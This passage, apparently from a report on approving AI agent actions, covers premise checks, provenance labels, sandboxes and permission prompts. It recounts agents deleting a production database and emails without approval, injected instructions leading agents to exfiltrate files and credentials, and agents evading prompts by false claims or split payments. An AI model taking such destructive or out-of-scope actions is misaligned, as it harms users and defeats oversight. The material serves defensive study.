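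Mistakes about a database's status do happen. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported incidents. In one, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The company presumably had records, independent of the agent, of the database's status and the freeze.

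### From a claim to a verdict

A premise check has five steps:

1. List the claims that must be true for the approval to be right.
2. Record who made each claim, such as the user, the agent or the author of a file the agent read.
3. For each claim, find a source that the agent could not have written or changed.
4. Query that source with software the agent does not control, using the exact target named in the tool call.
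5. Return "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unknown".

An agent that lists its own premises can leave out the false one, even without being dishonest. It may assume that a database isn't live without identifying that as a claim to check. An organisation can avoid the problem by writing the list in advance for each kind of dangerous action. For example, every deletion of stored data could require checks on what the data is, who uses it, whether a backup exists and who asked for the deletion. The agent could add claims or suggest records to look at, but it couldn't remove anything from the list. For actions that no list covers, a separate model could extract the claims from the tool call and the user's request, though it would probably miss some.

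Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, apply a similar approach to payments. Before their software reads any invoice or email, it uses the user's request to fix which transaction it is checking, the maximum amount and which sources count. A forged document can still contain a wrong account number, but it can't make the software check a different payment.

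Confirming a claim often takes more evidence than contradicting it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows this with a firm's claim that a person approves every external email. One email sent without a valid approval contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires a complete record of the emails sent. Similarly, one connection last night refutes the claim that nobody uses a database, but a log with no connections supports the claim only if the log would have recorded any that occurred.

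A check returns "unknown" when records are missing, a service doesn't respond or the evidence fits either conclusion. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent's behaviour met set criteria. If the system runs out of time on a criterion, it records "unmet" and marks the evidence as missing. An approver also needs to be able to tell contradicted claims from unknown ones, because a contradicted claim is a reason to refuse, while an unknown one may only be a reason to look further.

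### Four claims about one database

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database called `orders_copy` and writes, "This is an unused test copy. It has a backup, and you asked me to remove it." Software outside the agent's control checks the four claims.

| Claim | Independent source | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a test copy | Server labels that only the infrastructure team can change | "Environment: test", set when the team created the database | Confirmed |
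| Nobody uses it | The server's connection log | A complete log for the past 90 days, with no connections except the agent's own | Confirmed for 90 days |
| It has a backup | The backup service | A nightly backup job, but no record of whether it has ever succeeded | Unknown |
| The user wanted it gone | The user's messages, as the chat software stored them | "Delete orders_copy once you've checked that nothing needs it" | Confirmed, if nothing needs it |

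If the backup service had confirmed a recent, working backup, the developer could reasonably approve. The missing confirmation matters because a mistake could do more harm without a working backup.

Suppose the deletion would save one hour of work, and the other checks leave a 1% chance that someone needs the data. If someone did, restoring it from a backup would take four hours, and rebuilding it without one would take 500. The earlier rule was to approve if the chance of harm is below B / (B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss.

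| Result of the backup check | Expected loss if someone needs the data | Highest acceptable chance of harm | Decision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4 hours | 20% | Approve |
| Unknown, with even odds that a backup exists | 252 hours | 0.4% | Refuse for now |
| Contradicted | 500 hours | 0.2% | Refuse |

The developer can then ask the backup service to make a fresh copy, test that it restores, and approve the deletion. Or the developer can cut off access to the database for a week, so that anyone who needs it will complain before it is deleted. An approver who read only the agent's message would have had no reason to single out the backup claim, because the agent stated all four claims with equal confidence.

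If the connection log had shown a billing program using the database every night, the developer should have refused approval even if the other three claims were true. The developer should also have wondered what else the agent got wrong, including things nobody had checked.

A result can also go out of date. A program might start using the database an hour after the check, or someone might give the name `orders_copy` to a different database. The software should therefore look up the database by its permanent identifier and repeat the quick checks just before the deletion runs.

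### When the word "unverified" disappears

A check helps only if its result reaches the approver. In systems with several agents, the reviewer often reads a summary of earlier work, and the summary can keep a claim but omit that nobody has verified it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how this affects model reviewers.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each reviewer judged every action under four conditions. Each action stayed the same across conditions, and the claim was always "this action is authorized".

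| What accompanied the action | Approved by Llama-3.1-8B | Approved by Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim about authorisation | 24% | 75% |
| The claim, marked "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed to another agent | 5% | 9% |
| The claim alone | 60% | 98% |
| The claim, marked "VERIFIED" | 61% | 98% |

Removing the "unverified" framing raised approval from 5% to 60% for one model and from 9% to 98% for the other. Both models approved the claim with no status about as often as the claim marked "VERIFIED", so they treated a missing status as if it were "VERIFIED". The "VERIFIED" mark was only text in the note, so a hijacked agent could have written it too. A real system would have to ensure that only the checking software can set the status.

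Some reviewers ignored the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when the note made no claim, but 99% when it contained a claim marked as unverified. Naming the source of a claim was less effective than marking it unverified. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the actions when the claim was marked "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was marked "requester-reported". This suggests that printing "The agent says" above a description may not make a model reviewer much more careful.

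Ordinary summaries sometimes lost the status even without an attacker. Hu had models summarise the notes, and two other models judged that 10% to 13% of the summaries had lost the status completely. When models compressed the notes for storage in an agent's memory, 36% to 90% of the compressed notes lost it, depending on the model.

Hu then ran the whole chain of summary, memory and review. The three reviewers approved 0% to 5% of risky actions with the warning intact, and 57% to 81% after the chain. But with the warning intact, they also refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests, and after the chain they refused none. The warning had made them more cautious about everything without helping them distinguish risky from harmless requests.

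A better summariser kept the wording in 98% of cases, but reviewers approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries often stated the authorisation as the main point and moved the caveat to the end.

The same kind of loss may have caused a real incident. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts a case in which the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. The director attributed this to the agent losing the instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

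Hu also told reviewers to accept only verified authorisation. The instruction removed the effect in two models but increased it in a third. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing nearly all harmless requests, even those marked as verified.

Hu therefore proposes attaching the status to the claim as structured data, which the reviewer would read directly. Hu did not build such a system, and a smaller test suggests that the format alone won't protect the status. One summariser kept a structured status field in about 10% of notes and another in 85% to 88%, so the field would have to reach the reviewer without passing through a summariser.

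These results may not apply to the strongest current reviewers. Nine of the eleven models in the main test were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most were old by late 2026. The two hosted models were GPT-4o-mini, which is also old, and the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's approval rate rose from 6% to 98.5%, so the problem isn't limited to old models, but Hu's percentages don't show how often the reviewers in Claude Code or Codex would make this mistake.

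### Facts that coding agents' reviewers receive

Anthropic has given Claude Code's classifier more facts about the environment. The classifier now receives the repository's git status, which lists unsaved changes, before a command that could discard them. Anthropic says the classifier also checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code there. The upload command may look the same in each case, but sending a company's code to a public repository would leak it.

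The classifier still assumes some of these facts. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it treats a repository as private unless the repository's host and name, or other evidence the classifier can read, indicate otherwise. If the agent ran a command to look up the repository's visibility, the classifier wouldn't see the result in reviews that Claude Code requests itself. The user can supply this information by writing that the repository is public.

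Assuming a repository is private is cautious when the agent tries to copy code out of it, but permissive when the agent tries to put confidential material into it. Anthropic limits the second risk by instructing the classifier to block secrets and personal data even if the destination is private. A premise check would still return "unknown" instead of "private" when it couldn't confirm the repository's visibility.

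Unless an organisation lists its sensitive systems, the classifier treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. A live database on a server called `orders-copy` would not match that pattern.

Organisations can replace these guesses with their own descriptions of which repositories and servers they trust. The classifier ignores these descriptions in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could include settings that mark it as trusted. However, users can have Claude Code draft the descriptions from the project's files and recent commands, then accept or discard the whole draft. A user who accepts the draft without reading it may be letting the agent help set its own limits.

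Codex's reviewer can run read-only checks itself to look up missing facts, but OpenAI says it rarely does. More frequent checks could help, since reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study missed far fewer out-of-scope job cancellations when they could see who owned each job.

### Labels that record where a value came from

Software can also record where each piece of data came from as it arrives, so nobody has to work that out when the approval prompt appears. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a model turn the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the interpreter tracks the origin of each value and enforces the security policy at every tool call.

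*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two labels. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may receive it. Values from the user count as trusted, but values from tools may not. A policy for the small company could require every account number to come from its supplier records. If the program took the number from this morning's email instead, the interpreter could stop the payment, whatever the agent wrote about it. The "Readers" label could also stop raw invoice rows from reaching the auditor.

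*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public, and fixed rules then determine which tools the agent may use with that data. With suitable rules, it stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When policies were enforced and both systems used GPT-4o, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, partly because it could hide untrusted text from the main model until it was needed.

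In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish a file of secrets. The agent may follow the instruction and read the file, but the contents carry a "private" label, so the software stops the agent from posting them publicly.

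Developers can have the software ask a person for approval instead of blocking an action. The prompt names the tool and the label that would have caused the block. If the approver learns that private data is about to go to a public page, they have a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

FIDES has a weakness similar to the one Hu found in reviewers. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats its contents as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would probably cause more prompts. FIDES is already prone to label creep, since one untrusted document makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone removes it.

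An even bigger limitation is that knowing where information came from doesn't establish that it is true. A trusted supplier record can be out of date, and a new supplier's genuine bank details have to come from outside the company. Pandey and colleagues tested a rule modelled on CaMeL and FIDES on payments whose details came only from untrusted documents. No payments went through, whether fraudulent or legitimate.

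### Calling the supplier back

Accounts departments have a human version of the premise check. When an email in a supplier's name announces new bank details, a careful clerk phones the supplier before changing anything. The clerk uses a number from the company's own records, because a forged email could include a false one. A thief would need to control the supplier's phone line or the company's records, as well as the email, to defeat this check.

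Pandey and colleagues' software pays a supplier only if the bank's record of the account matches the supplier's name and the account is on a list the company approved when it took the supplier on. Both sources are separate from the documents the agent reads. In tests without the company's list, a payment to a thief's account went through if the name at the bank matched.

The paper also proves that no rule can safely approve a value whose only source might be controlled by an attacker, because a perfect forgery would look the same as a genuine invoice. Adding a source that the attacker can't reach makes it possible to tell the two apart.

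A supplier who really has changed banks will fail this check until someone updates the list, so the clerk still needs to make the call in that case. If the agent could update the list, a hijacked agent could add the thief's account.

When several independent sources contain the same fact, software can compare them. If an attacker may control up to k of N sources, the software can be sure of identifying the correct value only if

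N > 2k

Three sources are enough to tolerate one corrupted source, because the other two outvote it. Two sources can reveal a disagreement but not which one is right, so when they disagree, the software should refuse or ask a person.

Pandey and colleagues tested this rule with five models that read five documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the instruction, but the other four models followed it every time. Agents that trusted those four models' reading made a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. Agents that used the comparison rule made no wrong payments, although the researchers didn't test it with real models against an attacker who adapted to it.

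### Where checks can still go wrong

A source stops being independent if the agent has altered it. Microsoft says to assume that an agent can do by mistake, or for an attacker, anything it can do for its user. So if the agent can edit server labels, a "test" label shouldn't count as confirmation until someone has checked who set it and when. A label that appeared ten minutes before the agent asked to delete the server isn't good evidence, unlike one the infrastructure team set a year ago.

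Protecting a log against tampering doesn't help if the agent's own software writes it. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in such a log. The log used a hash chain, which reveals later edits, but the chain flagged none of the 28. A separate log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

Some facts leave no record that anyone can consult. In another example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, a firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage. An email from that hour has no matching approval. The firm can't conclude either that somebody approved the email or that nobody did, because the approval might have been in the missing part of the log.

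Even a complete log covers only a limited period. The 90-day connection log for `orders_copy` can't rule out a program that runs once a year to prepare tax figures. The developer could ask the finance team, but the software would first need information suggesting that such a program might exist.

A user's intentions are harder to check than facts about a database, but software can at least look for them in the user's own request. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that derives permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can create or widen a permission. The request can still be vague. "Delete the old copy" could refer to either of two databases, and only the user knows which.

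A user's "yes" may not show that the agent chose the right database, because someone who sees the agent's choice on the screen may just accept it. Asking the user to type the database's name before the prompt displays it would be a better test, but too slow for routine actions. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a verified approval can't show what the person understood.

The user's message can also repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose the user asks to delete `orders_copy` and calls it a test database because the agent described it that way earlier. The message is good evidence that the user wants the database deleted, but not that it is a test database.

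Checks that appear separate can share an origin. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 software packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, for evidence of which project each package came from. About 16% had three pieces of evidence that appeared independent, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so someone who broke into the project's GitHub repository could forge both.

A shared origin could be especially harmful in the database example. Suppose an engineer mislabels a live database as "test", and the backup service skips test databases. The label would make the deletion look safe, and the same error would leave the database without a backup. Using one model to read all the sources creates another shared weakness, because the model could misread every source in the same way.

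Checking the agent's claims takes money and time, because someone has to connect the checking software to each source and maintain the lists of required claims. The software also needs permission to read logs and messages, which makes it an attractive target.

Checking claims is less practical when sources are unreliable. If a request needs four sources and each fails to answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 19% of requests will have at least one claim that can't be checked. Refusing all of these would block many harmless actions, while sending them to people would bring back many of the prompts that approvers stop reading. If each source fails only 1% of the time, about 4% of requests will be affected. An organisation would therefore do better to check a few kinds of action reliably, such as deleting data or paying a new account, than to check every command against sources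 that often don't answer.

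## Reducing how much depends on the prompt

An organisation can also arrange an agent's work so that fewer actions need approval, and fewer decisions depend on what the approver reads in a prompt. It can limit what the agent can reach, decide some requests in advance, or let the user grant access through an ordinary act such as choosing a file. Each method still relies on some unverified assumption.

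### What a sandbox contains

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes boundaries that the user sets in advance instead of approving each shell command. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces two of them. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent can change files only in its working directory and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent with free network access could send out any secret keys it can read, and one with free file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway. The limits also cover every program that a command starts, so nobody has to predict what the script behind `npm run build` will do.

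What the agent says doesn't affect these limits. If a server isn't on the approved list, the sandbox blocks the connection whether the agent's stated reason for it is true, mistaken or planted by an attacker.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who would have answered 1,000 prompts answers 160. The figure is the company's own, comes without details of the users or tasks, and measures interruptions rather than harm. The remaining prompts should matter more, though. If one of the original 1,000 was for a dangerous action that needed to leave the sandbox, it is now one of 160.

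Much useful work has to leave the sandbox. An agent may need to download a package from a new server, publish code or change a live system, and Claude Code asks the user before it connects to a new address. The prompt therefore comes back for many of the actions that are hardest to undo. If the developer's database runs on another server, for example, the agent can't delete anything there until somebody allows the connection. After that, the network limit permits deletions as well as harmless queries. A read-only database account would prevent the deletions, and Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access is safe to deploy far more widely.

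Allowing an agent to reach a network address means trusting everything that anyone can do there. Anthropic learned this from Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which runs code inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The sandbox worked as designed and let the upload through because the address was allowed. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own credential.

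A sandbox that permits exceptions also depends on whoever grants them. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can cause a command to run without them. Cowork's original design had no component that could grant an exception. Anthropic chose this design because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. As a result, the agent can't do some things even when the user wants it to.

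Even a strict sandbox doesn't stop the agent from damaging what is inside it. Cowork reduces this risk by letting the agent read a folder but not change it, or change files but not delete them.

### Permissions that outlast the prompt

Many Claude Code users see fewer prompts because they have written rules that allow some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run nearly anything. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all users, about 48% of users have a very broad rule; if they are percentages of those who wrote a rule, about 24% do.

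Besides setting rules, users can avoid prompts by running Claude Code in bypass mode. About 62% of users had either used this mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Someone who allows all Python commands after seeing one harmless script is also approving every Python script the agent writes later, before anyone has described those scripts to them.

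These permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that each "always allow" click widens an agent's access, and that no product they surveyed had a principled way to narrow it again. They attribute the deletion of the production database at Replit to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work. Giving each permission an expiry date would be a simple partial fix.

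*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. The research proposals were more varied, but none combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Few of the proposals let users change their rules later, though the commercial agents did.

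### An experiment with rules that people write themselves

A rule written before the agent starts ought to be safer than a decision made mid-task, because the agent hasn't yet argued for any action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

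Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- In the first group, people allowed or refused every action.
- In the second, a model reviewed the actions and asked the person about some of them. Yan had fixed its decisions beforehand: it allowed eight actions and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, people first wrote four rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

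| | Approve every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required work through. The rules removed about seven prompts per person, but writing them took time, and the total time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

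People set most of the rules, 114 of 140, to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The rules covered 245 cases of overreach, blocking 31 and allowing 15. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Had they approved those prompts at the first group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of all the overreach, slightly more than the first group did. The weakness therefore lay mainly in how people answered the prompts, not in the rules they wrote.

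Yan's data don't show why they were so lenient. People who would have refused may have written "never" and so received no prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer. That can't explain the overall gap, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps someone who has chosen "ask" takes the prompt as a sign that their rule is working, much as some people in Li's study found security alerts reassuring. People also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take.

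Broad categories made it hard to commit to "never". Spending, sending and deleting each included both required and unwanted actions, so "never" could block something useful, and it did so 11 times. This wasn't the only reason people avoided it. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, where every attempt was overreach, though they could not have known that in advance.

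Nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and overreach was not always harmful. For example, everyone in the third group who was asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, which was reasonable. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the third group to even out the numbers, although the result was similar without them. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

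Rules like these need software that puts each tool in the right category. Yan tested a model that categorized tools by their names, descriptions and input formats, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Tool developers write those descriptions, and the test included no deliberately misleading ones. Yan concludes that this software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

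### Predicting what the user would say

If people won't commit to rules, software could try to learn their wishes from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with various tools. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no just for that occasion. The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's decisions, plus suggestions based on people who had decided similarly, and had it predict the rest.

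The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. The software would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and would have left the rest to the user.

Software that approved every request would have been right about 69% of the time, because that share of the decisions in the data were approvals. The predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of a person's earlier decisions, but reached 77.7% with decisions from only one to four earlier tasks. The researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which are presumably the easiest to predict. Its accuracy is unknown for cases where people wanted to decide each time, which is what most people wanted in Yan's experiment.

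A more basic objection is that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a predictor trained on their clicks could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything, and it would catch no dangerous requests. The catch rates measured earlier suggest that many of those clicks reveal little about what people want. Software that treated them as preferences would make lasting rules from approvals people gave without paying attention.

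Wu and colleagues avoided some of this problem. Their participants weren't trying to finish other work, and the survey asked about privacy first and warned them that the assistant might request too much. Even so, participants agreed to share unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it didn't. A predictor trained on such answers would learn the agent's mistake along with the user's preferences.

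Yan suggests using past decisions more cautiously. If a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient only and ask the user to confirm it. The user can then judge a specific rule deliberately, though a tired user might still accept it without thinking. Giving more weight to refusals and to decisions that users took time over would probably help.

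### Access through the user's own act

When someone attaches a file to an email, they usually choose it in a window that the operating system draws. The email program needs access only to that file, and the user grants that access by choosing it, so nobody has to ask "Allow this program to read your documents?" In 2012, Franziska Roesner and other researchers proposed extending this idea to resources such as cameras and location, an approach they called user-driven access control.

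A file picker removes the agent's explanation from the decision. The user starts from their own purpose and selects the file directly, so there is no proposal to evaluate, whereas an approval prompt has the user respond to an action the agent proposes and a reason it gives. Trusted software must draw the window in both cases.

In Cowork, the user selects a working folder, and the virtual machine can access only that folder and Cowork's own settings. If an injected instruction tells the agent to read the user's tax records in another folder, the agent can't, and no prompt appears that might persuade the user to allow it.

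The method is much harder to apply when the user delegates an open-ended task. People use agents partly to avoid working out which files, websites and accounts a task involves. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals arise as an agent works, so nobody can list every permission in advance. The developer who asked why the tests were slow didn't know that the answer might involve a database. The agent saves little work if the developer has to select every file and server, but selecting the whole project gives it access to many things that nobody considered individually.

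An agent can also reintroduce its own account by telling the user what to select. "Please choose the finance folder so that I can finish the report" is effectively an approval prompt. The same applies if the developer picks `orders_copy` from a list of databases after the agent has called it a test copy.

A third party can also steer what a user does. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but also told Claude to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that defences which compare an action with the user's instructions had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have reliably stopped it.

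### Deciding when to ask

Some prompts will remain, and each one takes attention from the others. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c the approver's catch rate, L the loss from a harmful action and t the cost of an interruption. Leaving aside harmless requests that people wrongly refuse, a prompt is worth showing if

p × c × L > t

In the earlier case, one action in 1,000 is harmful and reading a prompt takes ten seconds. If approvers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, each prompt saves an average of half a second of repair time when a mistake takes an hour to repair, and 49 seconds when it takes 100 hours. At the 5% catch rate measured after 50 prompts, the 49 seconds fall to 18. A needless prompt therefore takes time to answer and can also make later prompts less effective.

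Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the timing of checks during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. An early check limits how much the agent has to redo, but every check takes time.

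Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + fix + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. Software works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimise the total. The chance of an error-free run falls quickly as the task gets longer. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps without an error 59% of the time, and ten steps 35% of the time.

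Forty-eight people then tried the schedule on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using a simulated agent with planted errors. The schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to review.

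The model minimises the user's time, and its assumptions suit filling a shopping basket better than enforcing a security boundary. It assumes that people always recognise an error when they check and that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but an agent can't take back an email that has already reached a stranger. The success rates also come from an agent that makes accidental mistakes, whereas an attacker could wait for a stretch with no checks. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. Such checks would have to come before the action, even if the agent has been reliable so far.

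Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off between asking more often and tiring the approver when an agent is under attack. The agent worked through sessions of ten tasks, and each prompt made the simulated approver more likely to approve the next one. With no prompts, 62% of attacks succeeded. Asking about everything reduced this to 35%, and asking only about amounts of money and new payees reduced it to 31%. The researchers assumed the fatigue effect rather than measuring it in people, and changing its strength changed which policy did best, so the small advantage of selective asking is not evidence that it works better for real users.

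Of the 31% failure rate under selective asking, 25 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt, and six came from attacks that got past one. A clearer prompt would therefore improve that policy little. It would help more to choose better which actions need approval, or to have a sandbox block some of the dangerous ones outright.

A system should not rely on the agent's claims to decide whether to show an approval prompt. In one of the simulated attacks, an agent claimed that the user had asked it to write something to its memory, and the policy allowed the change without approval. Attackers can also keep each action below the threshold that triggers a prompt. When the agent split a payment into small amounts, the attack succeeded every time, whichever kind of approval prompt the system used. It failed every time once the software kept a running total and required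 a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.
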